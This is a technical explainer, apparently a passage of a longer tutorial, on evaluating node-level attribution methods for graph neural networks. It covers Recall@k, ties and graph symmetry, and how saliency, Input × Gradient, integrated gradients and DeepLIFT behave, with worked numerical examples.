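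Attribution mass is the share of the total score that falls on reasoning nodes, here (0.9 + 0.2) / 1.8 = 61%. When some scores are negative, researchers use either absolute values or only the positive scores. Mass is the only measure in the table that depends on how large the scores are. Squaring every score in the example leaves the ranking, recall and AUROC unchanged but raises the mass to 76%. Comparing explainers by mass therefore partly compares the scales they use for their scores.

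### High accuracy with low recall

Accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability*, introduced GISST, which learns importance weights for edges and features while the GNN trains. They compared it with attention weights, gradients and GNNExplainer on versions of the motif tasks of Ying and colleagues with added node features. These are the edge results on their version of BA-Shapes, called Noisy BA-House:

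| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.978 | 0.588 | 0.250 |
| Gradients | 0.979 | 0.650 | 0.275 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.971 | 0.324 | 0.217 |
| GISST | 0.980 | 0.708 | 0.288 |

All four methods classify at least 97% of the edges correctly and miss more than 70% of the edges that matter. The cause is class imbalance, meaning that irrelevant edges far outnumber relevant ones. The table even allows a rough estimate of the imbalance. If p is the share of edges that belong to the house, then

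1 − accuracy = p × (1 − recall) + p × recall × (1/precision − 1)

where the first term counts the house edges that a method missed and the second counts the other edges that it marked by mistake. Solving for p gives about 2.4% for each of the four methods. A method that marked no edges at all would thus have an accuracy of about 0.976, higher than GNNExplainer's, with a recall of 0.

In Noisy Tree-Cycle, the relevant share is about 29% by the same calculation. Accuracy was lower there (0.76 to 0.81), even though recall was higher (0.38 to 0.57).

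Another reason recall is low on Noisy BA-House is that Lin and colleagues kept only enough edges to form a subgraph of at least five nodes. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of marked edges to edges in the house, which is about 0.67 for GNNExplainer and just over 0.4 for the other three. GISST's recall could hardly have been above 0.4 even if every edge it marked had been right.

Lin and colleagues' feature scores need to be compared with chance. Of the 50 features, 40 were informative, and the score was the fraction of the top 40 that were informative. A random ranking would score 40/50 = 0.80 on average. The lowest possible score is 0.75, because only ten features are uninformative, so at least 30 of any 40 must be informative. On Noisy BA-House, gradients scored 0.80, the chance level, and GNNExplainer and GISST both scored 0.75, the minimum. GISST had the best average over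 the four tasks, at 0.825.

### Ties

When several nodes tie at the cut-off, Recall@k depends on how the software orders them. In Model A with two marked nodes, slightly changing any mark leaves the output at 1, so saliency gives all six nodes a score of 0. If the software lists tied nodes by number, the top two are nodes 1 and 2, which are the marked nodes, so Recall@2 is 1. If the marked nodes had been 5 and 6, Recall@2 would be 0 for the same explanation.

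Averaging over all possible orders of the tied nodes removes this dependence:

expected Recall@k = (a + q × r/g) / |R|

Here a is the number of reasoning nodes ranked above the tied group, q is the number of places left for the group, g is its size, and r is the number of reasoning nodes in it. Model A scores (0 + 2 × 2/6) / 2 = 1/3. This is the chance level, which is fair for an explanation that does not distinguish between nodes.

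Ties also affect AUROC, which usually counts a tied pair as half a success. The formula in Groß and colleagues counts only pairs in which the reasoning node scores strictly higher, so an explainer that gave every node the same score would get 0 instead of 0.5.

### Symmetric graphs

*Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Tao and Tan, 2026) shows that ties among high scores often come from symmetry. An automorphism is a renumbering of a graph's nodes that leaves its edges and node features unchanged. For example, the molecule 1,4-dinitrobenzene has a nitro group at each end of a ring, and turning the molecule around swaps the groups. Message passing doesn't depend on the numbering, so matching atoms in the two groups get identical vectors and gradients, and therefore equal scores from saliency and Input × Gradient. The same holds for DeepLIFT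 if the reference input is also the same for both groups.

A top-k list can still include one group and leave out the other. If either group alone is enough for the prediction, listing one is an arbitrary choice, listing both makes the explanation larger than necessary, and offering them as alternatives no longer gives a single explanation. Xu, Tao and Tan prove that one of these drawbacks is unavoidable whenever a symmetry maps every minimal explanation to a different one.

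The sizes of the interchangeable sets determine whether a list of k edges has to split one. If the highest-scored sets have 2, 4 and 4 edges, and no two sets share a score, then k = 2, 6 or 10 keeps every set whole, while k = 5 splits the second. In the symmetric graphs from three real datasets, between 19.5% and 39.8% of the values of k from 1 to 20 forced a split. Xu, Tao and Tan checked 21,298 cases, and the criterion agreed with a direct test on the model in all of them.

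They looked most closely at MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. In 25 of these molecules, two nitro groups are interchangeable. The researchers explained a three-layer GCN and kept the ten highest-scored edges of each molecule:

| Explainer | Ratio of the two groups' scores | Molecules with exactly one group in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 6 of 25 |
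| Saliency | 1.00 | 3 of 25 |
| GNNExplainer | 1.67 | 6 of 25 |

In each of these cases, the researchers swapped the group shown for the other one, and the model's output stayed the same, up to rounding error. The rates are imprecise because there are only 25 molecules. For example, the interval around 6 of 25 (24%) runs from 11.5% to 43.4%.

Gradient methods give the two groups equal scores, so the order in which the software stores the edges determines which group is included in the list. GNNExplainer instead optimises its weights, and nothing forces the result to be symmetric. In one molecule it gave the groups scores of 3.515 and 1.198, although the model's outputs on the two corresponding subgraphs were identical. Across three architectures, the asymmetry of its scores was between 0.14 and 0.17, compared with about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for gradient methods, which is rounding error. GNNExplainer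 therefore produces fewer exact ties, but its ranking of two interchangeable groups is no more informative than the storage order of the edges.

If the list of reasoning nodes contains both nitro groups, an explanation with either group overlaps with it equally, so the arbitrary choice between them doesn't change Recall@k. If the list contains only one group, recall can depend on how the atoms are numbered. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues solve this problem by accepting whichever copy fits the explanation best.

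The problem is harder to solve when the ground truth gives different labels to atoms that the model cannot distinguish. The GCN that Xu, Tao and Tan used does not take bond types as input, so it treats the two oxygens of a nitro group as identical, though chemists usually draw one with a double bond and the other with a single. Every molecule in MUTAG has at least one such pair of atoms. If a rule labelled only one atom of a pair as a reasoning node, no gradient explainer could reliably rank it above the other.

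The most popular synthetic tasks largely avoid symmetry by accident. Ying and colleagues' generator attaches each house through a node off its mirror axis, which breaks the symmetry, and Xu, Tao and Tan found no symmetric cases in BA-Shapes. But 38.7% of cases in Tree-Cycles and 44.0% in Tree-Grid had a symmetry relevant to the explained prediction.

To fix this, they propose adding whole sets of interchangeable edges until the list has at least k edges. On MUTAG, this removed every arbitrary choice and added 0.43 edges per molecule on average. Common software handles ties inconsistently. The original GNNExplainer code applies a threshold and keeps both alternatives, while PyTorch Geometric takes the top k and keeps one.

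### How published studies set k

Papers from 2025 and 2026 rarely use the name recall@k for node scores and mostly report similar metrics. Several set k to the number of reasoning nodes, a practice that goes back at least to *PGM-Explainer* (2020), where k is the number of nodes in the motif. A GNN does not always need the whole motif, so letting PGM-Explainer return fewer than k nodes raised its precision on one task from 0.885 to 0.942.

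Groß and colleagues likewise set k = |R| for Jaccard@k. *QGShap* (2025), which uses quantum computing to speed up explanations, reports how often the target nodes are among the top k, with two target nodes and k = 2.

*QGraphLIME* (2025), an explainer for quantum versions of GNNs, uses several values of k. For tasks with one target node, it reports how often that node is in the top one or top three, which equals average Recall@1 and Recall@3. For tasks with two targets, it reports how often the top two nodes include at least one target and how often they include both, then does the same for the top six. Average recall at each k is the mean of the two rates. For example, if the top two include at least one target in 90% of graphs and both in 50%, average Recall@2 is 0.7.

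For real molecules, Xu, Tao and Tan chose ten edges because the original GNNExplainer paper had used that number. A fixed number is easy to apply without a list of reasoning nodes, but the highest possible score and the score expected by chance then vary from molecule to molecule.

*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* instead plots recall as k grows, for edges in BA-2Motifs and for walks (sequences of connected nodes) in Infection. Recall of the true chain of infection was 94.22% for the top five walks. With a curve like this, researchers don't have to justify a single value of k, and it would work equally well for nodes.

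## Saliency and Input × Gradient

Saliency and Input × Gradient both start from the gradient of the output with respect to every input feature. Write y for the output and x_{v,f} for feature f of node v. The scores of node v are

Saliency(v) = Σ_f |∂y/∂x_{v,f}|

Input × Gradient(v) = Σ_f x_{v,f} · ∂y/∂x_{v,f}

With one feature per node, these reduce to |∂y/∂x_v| and x_v · ∂y/∂x_v.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan et al., 2013) introduced saliency maps for image classifiers, to highlight the areas of an image that distinguish a class. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019) applied the idea to graphs, summing the squares of the gradients instead of their absolute values. This can change how nodes rank. For example, a node with gradients 3 and 0 has a lower sum of absolute values than a node with gradients 2 and 2 (3 against 4), but a higher sum of squares (9 against 8).

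Definitions of saliency still differ. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the absolute gradient, as above. A thesis by Perez Zambrano (2025), *Explainable GNNs in Biomedicine*, gives two formulas, one of which multiplies the absolute gradient by the input. If all features are 0 or 1, that version is the absolute value of Input × Gradient, so it is worth checking the formula before comparing two papers' results for "saliency".

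Both methods need only one forward and one backward pass per prediction, but in node classification each target node needs its own backward pass. Llorente, Boal and colleagues point out in *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) that a single pass for several targets adds their gradients. A neighbour that raises one target's output by 1 and lowers another's by 1 would then get a score of 0. To save time, they split the graph into clusters and explain one node from each cluster at the same time. Copying the nodes at the cluster borders keeps the scores the same but takes more memory.

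### The gradient through a message-passing layer

Consider one GCN layer on an undirected graph, with a single feature per node and a single weight w:

z_v = Σ_{u ∈ N(v) ∪ {v}} w · x_u / √(d_u d_v)

h_v = ReLU(z_v)

Here d_v is the degree of v, counting the node itself. A change in x_u reaches the output through u and each of its neighbours, so the chain rule gives

∂y/∂x_u = Σ_{v ∈ N(u) ∪ {u}} ∂y/∂h_v · 1(z_v > 0) · w / √(d_u d_v)

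where 1(z_v > 0) is 1 if the ReLU at v is active and 0 otherwise. Training determines w and influences ∂y/∂h_v, but the number of terms and the degrees come from the graph.

A star-shaped graph, with a central node and four neighbours that have no other edges, shows how much this matters. Suppose w = 1, every ReLU is active and the readout adds up the nodes' vectors. The central node then has a gradient of 1/5 + 4/√10 = 1.46, and each outer node has 1/2 + 1/√10 = 0.82. With unscaled sums, as in a GIN, the gradients are 5 and 2. If each node takes the mean over itself and its neighbours, they are 2.2 and 0.7. The central node scores between 1.8 and 3.1 times as high as the others, even if all five matter equally to the task.

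These scores are faithful because a mark on the central node raises this model's output more. But the same effect can make well-connected base nodes score higher than the motif nodes in a BA graph, which lowers recall.

With several layers, He, Rafiey and colleagues write the gradient as a sum over every path from the node to the output, where each path contributes a product of one factor per layer. A path can stay at a node for a layer, because each node also passes its vector to itself. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses matrix notation, in which a GCN layer multiplies the node vectors by a normalised adjacency matrix Ã. Without ReLUs, K layers multiply them by Ã^K. Each entry of Ã^K is a sum over all K-step paths between two nodes, where each path contributes the product of its degree factors.

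The earlier Infection example shows what path counts do to saliency. Its edges are A → B → D, C → D, G → F → E → D and D → H, and A and G are infected. Take a simplified two-layer network without ReLUs, in which every layer adds a node's own number to those of its incoming neighbours. These are the scores for its output at D:

| Node | Infected | Reasoning node | Saliency | Input × Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
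| A | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| B | no | yes | 2 | 0 |
| C | no | no | 2 | 0 |
| D | no | yes | 1 | 0 |
| E | no | no | 2 | 0 |
| F | no | no | 1 | 0 |

B, C and E each get a saliency score of 2 because information from each can reach D in two ways. It can move to D in the first layer and stay there, or stay at its own node in the first layer and move to D in the second. These are saliency's three highest-ranked nodes, so its Recall@3 is 1/3, below the chance level of 1/2 for six nodes. Input × Gradient ranks A first and the other five nodes equally, so its expected Recall@3 is 0.6 when ties are broken at random.

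Adding layers changes the scores again. If a single route of s steps leads from a node to the target, a K-layer network has "K choose s" (the binomial coefficient) paths between them. With four layers, nodes at distances 0 to 4 have 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths, so nodes two steps away score highest wherever the infection came from.

A trained network has unequal weights and ReLUs, which can offset these counts. The infection arriving from A can activate a ReLU at B that stays inactive at C. Without ReLUs, the gradients wouldn't depend on who is infected, so saliency could never distinguish B from C.

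### Sensitivity and contribution

Saliency measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in a feature. Input × Gradient estimates the feature's contribution to the output, meaning how far the output would fall if the feature were set to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant as the feature changes.

Saliency and Input × Gradient score nodes differently on Model A, whose output is y = 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of six marks. When one node has a mark of 0.5 and the others have 0, s = y = 0.5. Raising any mark slightly would raise the output by the same amount, so all six gradients are 1. Saliency therefore gives every node a score of 1, while Input × Gradient gives 0.5 to the marked node and 0 to the rest. With ties broken at random, Recall@1 is 1/6 for saliency and 1 for Input × Gradient.

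The six nodes are equally sensitive, so saliency measures sensitivity correctly, but it is a poor guide to which node produced the output. Baldassarre and Azizpour saw this in their infection task. When they explained why a healthy person became infected, saliency put high relevance on that person, because someone sicker at the start would also be sicker at the end.

Nerini and colleagues compared saliency and Input × Gradient by replacing features in order of their scores and recording how often the prediction worsened faster than with a random order. In node classification, the rate was 0.94 for Input × Gradient and 0.61 for saliency, where 0.5 is roughly chance.

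In Model A, the Input × Gradient scores add up to the output, 0.5, a property called completeness. Input × Gradient has this property for ReLU networks without bias terms, because doubling all their inputs doubles the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that its completeness holds only for linear models, which is too strict. Model A has a bias, the constant 1 inside its ReLU, and its scores no longer add up to the output once s reaches 1.

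### Saturation

With full marks on nodes 1 and 2, the ReLU in Model A receives −1, where its slope is zero. This causes the six-way tie under saliency described earlier. Input × Gradient also gives every node a score of 0, so its expected Recall@2 is at chance too.

Saturation can occur even without redundant evidence. With a single full mark, s = 1 and the ReLU is exactly at its bend, where most software sets the slope to 0. The marked node again scores 0, although removing its mark would change the answer from yes to no.

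The usual remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs. For Model A with two marks and a reference of zeros, the marks grow together from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path, until s reaches 1, and 0 for the second half. Its average is 0.5, so nodes 1 and 2 score 0.5 each and the others score 0. Recall@2 is now 1, and the scores add up to the full output.

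Integrated gradients requires a reference input and one backward pass per step of the path. In Nerini and colleagues' benchmark, it took roughly 100 times as long as Input × Gradient, with little or no gain in faithfulness. Saturation apparently changed few rankings on those datasets, where the models had only two layers.

On synthetic graphs where several nodes carried the signal, Higgins and colleagues found that integrated gradients put a much larger share of its score on those nodes than saliency did. For signals spread over a pathway, the share was 72% for integrated gradients and 46% for saliency. Saturation may account for some of this gap, but integrated gradients also multiplies by the input and saliency does not, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

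The problem also occurs in language models. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which traces the internal circuits behind language models' stated confidence, notes that multiplying activations by gradients can miss a crucial neuron when that neuron is fully active. To address this, it also uses integrated gradients.

SmoothGrad, which averages the absolute gradient over many noisy copies of the input, is less effective in Model A. If the noise on each mark has a standard deviation of 0.5, s falls below 1 in about 21% of copies. Every node therefore gets a score of about 0.21, and the tie remains. Multiplying by the marks would break the tie in favour of nodes 1 and 2. SmoothGrad also needs one backward pass per copy and a choice of noise level.

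Integrated gradients can also give a score of 0 to an input that matters. *IG2* (2024) gives the example y = max(x_1, x_2 − 1), with both inputs at 3 and a reference of zeros. On the straight path from the reference to the input, x_1 is always larger than x_2 − 1, so x_2 gets a score of 0. Yet if x_1 were 0, x_2 would still keep the output at 2. *IG2* gives x_2 a nonzero score by using a different path and reference, which it has to construct for each input. DeepLIFT avoids the problem of zero gradients by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

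### Nodes with zero or uninformative features

Input × Gradient gives a score of 0 to any node whose features are all zero, however large its gradient. In the Infection table, this hides B and D because the healthy state happens to be coded as 0, even though it is as real a fact about a node as infection is.

Values near zero can cause the same problem. In one task from Higgins and colleagues, the label depended only on whether one node's value was above or below zero. Saliency always ranked that node first, while integrated gradients did so 70% of the time. This is plausibly because integrated gradients multiplies by the distance from the reference. If the reference is zero, a value just above zero gets a low score even when it determines the label.

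In tasks such as BA-Shapes, the node features carry no information. If every node has the single feature 1, Input × Gradient equals the gradient, so it differs from saliency only in sign. If every node has the feature 0, Input × Gradient is 0 for every node. Even when the scores are not zero, they measure the effect of changing a feature that never varies in the data, whereas the label depends on the edges.

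Path nodes such as B matter because of the information that passes through them. Baldassarre and Azizpour therefore proposed combining explanations from several message-passing steps, so that the result includes intermediate nodes and connections. One can also give each edge a weight of 1 and take the gradient with respect to that weight. According to *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs* (2024), the gradient's size shows how much the edge influences the output, and its sign shows the direction of that influence.

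In the simplified Infection network, the output at D is the product of the weights on A → B and B → D, because A is the only infected node within two steps. Both edges have a gradient of 1, and all other edges have a gradient of 0. Adding up the edge scores at each node gives 1 for A, 2 for B, 1 for D and 0 for every other node, so Recall@3 rises to 1.

He, Rafiey and colleagues explain why this works. The gradient for an edge in a given layer includes the vector the edge carries there. By the second layer, B's vector contains the infection from A, even though B's own feature is 0. In a linear GNN, the result equals the effect of removing the edge from that layer.

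Edge gradients still take one backward pass, but the model has to accept edge weights and the researcher has to convert the edge scores to node scores. The gradients also vanish when a ReLU is inactive, so they do not solve the saturation problem. They are closely related to what GNNExplainer optimises.

### How the features are encoded

Swapping the codes for marked and unmarked nodes can change an explanation even if the model gives the same answers. Suppose Model A receives x′_v = 1 − x_v and reverses this change internally. In the case with one mark of 0.5, the marked node still has the value 0.5, but the others now have 1, and every gradient is −1. The Input × Gradient scores are −0.5 for the marked node and −1 for the others, so ranking by absolute value now puts the marked node last instead of first.

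This swap does not affect saliency, but a change of units does. If a feature changes from fractions to percentages, its values are multiplied by 100, and its gradient and saliency are divided by 100. Its Input × Gradient score stays the same. Features with different units therefore need a common scale before anyone adds their saliency scores.

One-hot encoding gives each category its own 0-or-1 feature, so no node has only zeros. But it also lets models compute the same count in two ways. In a six-node graph, one model can count the marked nodes directly, while another subtracts the number of unmarked nodes from six. Both give the same answer on every valid input, but Input × Gradient highlights the marked nodes in the first model and the unmarked nodes in the second. Both explanations correctly reflect their model's computation, but only one would score well on Recall@k.

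### Lost signs and cancelled gradients

Saliency discards the sign of the gradient, so evidence against a prediction looks the same as evidence for it. In Faber and colleagues' Saturation task, where the label is the more common colour among a node's neighbours, saliency also fails to distinguish red and blue neighbours from gray ones. Suppose a linear model has one feature for red, with a weight of 1, and one for blue, with a weight of −1. Gray nodes have zeros in both features. Every neighbour has the gradients 1 and −1, so saliency gives them all a score of 2. Input × Gradient gives red neighbours 1, blue neighbours −1 and gray neighbours 0.

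In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) compared signed and absolute scores on images. They trained classifiers to predict a chosen class whenever an image contained a planted trigger, then checked how much of the trigger each method found. Absolute scores worked better for gradient methods. This is a better test of faithfulness than most because the trigger is known to drive the prediction, but the result may not carry over to graphs.

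Taking absolute values cannot recover effects that have cancelled. If a node raises the output by 2 through one neighbour and lowers it by 2 through another, its gradient is zero before either formula applies. Scoring each path separately would reveal both effects, but the number of paths grows quickly with the number of layers. In Longa and colleagues' Infection graph, a node has about four incoming edges and can also pass on its own vector, so there are roughly 5³ = 125 paths through three layers and 625 through four.

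Networks that aggregate with a maximum lose evidence in another way. Baldassarre and Azizpour point out that a maximum passes the gradient back to only one of its inputs. If a person has three sick neighbours, any of whom could explain the infection, two of them may get no credit. Baldassarre and Azizpour suggest searching for all inputs that would have led to a similar prediction, though this takes more computation. Sums and means avoid the problem because they pass the gradient to every neighbour.

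### Logits and probabilities

A classifier first computes a score called a logit for each class, then converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function. Either can serve as y. With two classes, logits z_1 and z_2, and probabilities p_1 and p_2, the general formula in Lerma and Lucas (2023), *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, becomes

∂p_1/∂x = p_1 · p_2 · (∂z_1/∂x − ∂z_2/∂x)

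When the model is confident, p_1 · p_2 is tiny (about 0.001 at p_1 = 0.999). This factor is the same for every node, so it doesn't change the ranking until p_1 rounds to exactly 1. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, that happens once the logits differ by about 17, and all nodes then tie with a score of 0.

Explaining the logit of one class avoids this but ignores the other class. Suppose node u raises both logits at a rate of 3, while node v raises z_1 at a rate of 1 and lowers z_2 at a rate of 1. The gradient of z_1 is 3 for u and 1 for v, so u ranks first. But u has no effect on the probabilities, because it raises both logits equally. Lerma and Lucas show that two models can have identical probabilities but very different logit gradients.

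They generally favour probabilities but recommend logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients, which would include saliency and Input × Gradient. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice as still debated and reports that most methods use logits, although these can also highlight image regions that belong to other classes. In Yang and colleagues' trigger experiments, logits located the planted region better.

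For two classes, explaining the difference z_1 − z_2 solves both problems without extra computation. It gives the same ranking as the probability but has no shrinking factor, and anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. With more classes, the researcher has to choose which other class's logit to subtract, and the result may depend on that choice.

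## DeepLIFT

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT. The method uses differences from a neutral reference input instead of gradients, so it can give a node a nonzero score even where the node's gradient is zero.

### Multipliers and the Rescale rule

Write t for the activation of a neuron on the actual input, t⁰ for its activation on the reference input, and Δt = t − t⁰ for the difference. DeepLIFT gives each input x_i a contribution C(x_i, t), and the contributions must add up to the difference:

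Σ_i C(x_i, t) = Δt

This is the completeness property again, measured from the reference. The multiplier of x for t is the contribution per unit of difference:

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

It resembles a gradient, but over a finite distance. Multipliers also obey a chain rule. If the inputs x_i feed neurons y_j, which feed an output z, then

m(x_i, z) = Σ_j m(x_i, y_j) · m(y_j, z)

One backward pass therefore gives the scores of all inputs.

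Each kind of step in the network has its own rule. In a linear step, the multiplier of an input is its weight. Biases get no credit because they are the same in both runs. For a step with a single input, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δy/Δx, the change in the step's output divided by the change in its input. If Δx is close to zero, the rule uses the gradient instead.

Take Model A, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − s), with marks on nodes 1 and 2 and a reference of all zeros:

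| Quantity | Actual input | Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 − s | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| ReLU(1 − s) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| y | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ReLU's multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5, although its gradient is 0. The steps before and after it each have a multiplier of −1, so every mark has a multiplier of 0.5. Nodes 1 and 2 score 0.5 each, and the other four score 0 because their marks equal the reference. DeepLIFT's recall@2 is 1, compared with 1/3 for saliency and Input × Gradient.

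In a GCN layer, the Rescale rule replaces the factor 1(z_v > 0) in the gradient with Δh_v/Δz_v. Node degrees and the number of paths stay in the formula, so DeepLIFT also tends to favour well-connected nodes.

### The choice of reference input

With a reference of all ones, s is 6 and the output is 1. An input with two marks also gives an output of 1, so DeepLIFT has no difference to divide among the nodes and gives every node a score of 0. Recall@2 falls to the chance level of 1/3.

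For a graph with no marks, the all-ones reference is more informative than the all-zeros reference. The output is 0, compared with 1 at the all-ones reference, and each of the six nodes scores −1/6 because its mark is missing. The all-zeros reference is identical to the input, so every node scores 0.

A reference that looks neutral can also fail. If each node is given the graph's average mark, 1/3, s stays at 2, so the output doesn't change and every node scores 0. Shuffling the marks among the nodes has the same effect, as it would in any model that depends only on their sum.

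*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) identifies the reference and the rule for nonlinear steps as DeepLIFT's only crucial settings. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) finds that a feature with a high score under one reference can be irrelevant under another. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to choose a reference by asking what they want to measure differences against. For images of handwritten digits, they used zeros, the value of the background. For DNA, they used the average frequency of each letter, or averaged the scores over several references, each a shuffled copy of the sequence.

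DeepSHAP, an extension of DeepLIFT, also averages the scores over several references. In Model A, averaging over the all-zeros and all-ones references gives nodes 1 and 2 a score of 0.25 each and the others 0. The ranking is right again, though only one of the two references contributed to it.

### Evidence that has to occur together

The Rescale rule can miss one side of a condition that needs two things at once. Take a graph with ten nodes, of which a = 3 are red, b = 2 are blue and five are gray. The model computes the smaller of the two counts, which is positive only if both colours are present:

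y = min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

The reference is a graph with only gray nodes, so a and b are both 0 there. The ReLU's input and output are both 1, up from 0 at the reference, so its multiplier is 1. The red count contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, so the red nodes score 0, like the gray ones. The blue count contributes 2, so each blue node scores 1.

But the output would fall to 0 without the red nodes. If the reasoning nodes are all five coloured nodes, the expected Recall@5 is 0.625, not far above chance (0.5). Input × Gradient and integrated gradients give the same scores as Rescale.

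Shrikumar and colleagues proposed a second rule, RevealCancel, for such cases. It separates the positive part of the change in a step's input, Δz⁺, from the negative part, Δz⁻, and measures the effect of each part both with and without the other. For a step h = f(z), the effect of the positive part is

Δh⁺ = ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰)] + ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

and Δh⁻ has the same form with the two parts exchanged. The multipliers are Δh⁺/Δz⁺ and Δh⁻/Δz⁻.

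In the example, z⁰ = 0, Δz⁺ = 3 and Δz⁻ = −2. This gives

Δh⁺ = ½ (3 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 2

Δh⁻ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 3) = −1

The red count now contributes 3 − 2 = 1, and the blue count contributes 0 + 1 = 1. Each red node scores 1/3 and each blue node 1/2, so Recall@5 is 1.

The failure depends on how the network combines the evidence. If a graph has at most one node of each colour, ReLU(a + b − 1) gives the same answers as min(a, b). With one red and one blue node, the ReLU's input rises from −1 in the baseline run to 1, and its output rises from 0 to 1. Its multiplier is therefore 0.5, and Rescale gives each node 0.5. If the network instead computes a − ReLU(a − b), the ReLU receives 0 in both runs. Rescale then uses the gradient, which most software sets to 0 at that point, so the red node gets all the credit. Rescale can therefore handle some tasks that require two chemical groups, but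 a network's accuracy does not show which computation it learned.

Shrikumar and colleagues found the problem in a trained network. They generated random DNA sequences of 200 letters and inserted two short patterns, GATA1 and TAL1, named after the proteins that bind to them. Equal numbers of sequences had both patterns, only GATA1, only TAL1 or neither. When the network had to detect both patterns together, Rescale, integrated gradients and Input × Gradient sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern a score of zero or less, but RevealCancel did not.

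However, RevealCancel can give nonzero scores to irrelevant nodes. Suppose a ReLU receives +2 from one neighbour and −2 from another, with a reference of zeros. The ReLU returns 0 for both the input and the reference, but RevealCancel gives the neighbours contributions of 1 and −1, even if their inputs are only noise. On the DNA task, Shrikumar and colleagues got cleaner scores by using Rescale in the early layers, which detect the patterns, and RevealCancel only in the later layer that combines them. But on digit images, using Rescale in some of the layers made the results worse.

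The DeepLIFT paper also recommends explaining the logits instead of the probabilities, and subtracting each feature's average contribution over all classes from its contribution to the class being explained. With two classes, the result for class 1 is half the feature's contribution to the difference between the logits, z_1 − z_2, so both rank the nodes in the same order.

### Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

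*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines the integrated gradients score of feature i as

IG_i = (x_i − x_i⁰) · ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂x_i (x⁰ + α(x − x⁰)) dα

where x⁰ is the reference input and the path is a straight line. DeepLIFT approximates this in a single backward pass. According to *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), the Rescale rule amounts to applying integrated gradients to one layer at a time.

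The results can differ when a network has several layers, because the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. Consider

y = ReLU(ReLU(a − 1) + b − 1)

with a = 2, b = 1 and a reference of zeros. Both ReLUs have a Rescale multiplier of 0.5, so a contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and b contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. On the straight line, the gradients are zero for the first two-thirds of the way and 1 after that. Integrated gradients therefore gives 2/3 to a and 1/3 to b.

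This network can be rewritten without changing its output for any a and b:

y = b − 1 + ReLU(ReLU(a + b − 2) − b + 1)

Integrated gradients still gives 2/3 and 1/3, but DeepLIFT's scores change from two equal values to 2/3 and 1/3. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes this as a failure of implementation invariance, the requirement that scores depend only on the function a network computes. Some dependence on the implementation may be acceptable to someone who wants to know how a particular network arrives at its output. But it complicates comparisons between architectures, because their DeepLIFT scores can differ even if the models agree on every input.

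Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes it back layer by layer. In its basic form, each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, where a contribution is weight times activation. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with no bias and a relevance of 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. LRP has no reference input, so it divides the output itself instead of the output's difference from a reference value. A common variant, ε-LRP, adds a small number ε to the denominator, which is the sum of the contributions, to avoid dividing by zero.

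### When the methods give identical scores

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) showed in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that these methods share one form. Each multiplies a feature, or its difference from the reference, by some version of the gradient. For a nonlinear step f with input z, and z⁰ on the reference, the versions are:

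| Method | What takes the place of the slope |
|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | the slope at z |
| ε-LRP, with negligible ε | f(z) / z |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰) |
| Integrated gradients | the slope itself, with the whole gradient averaged along the line |

Input × Gradient, DeepLIFT, ε-LRP and integrated gradients give the same scores in a network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs, with no biases and a reference of zeros. Every neuron is 0 on the reference, so DeepLIFT's ratio becomes ReLU(z)/z, where z is the input to the ReLU. This ratio equals the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. ε-LRP uses the same ratio. For integrated gradients, multiplying the input by a positive α multiplies every z by α, so the same ReLUs are active along the whole line from the reference to the input and the gradient doesn't change.

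The network for min(a, b) is of this kind, which is why three of the methods gave the red nodes a score of zero. GCNs and GINs are too if they have no biases, because adding up neighbours with fixed weights is a linear step. Input × Gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give the same scores on such a model, so if a study reports the same recall for all three, their agreement is no more evidence for the ranking than any one of them alone.

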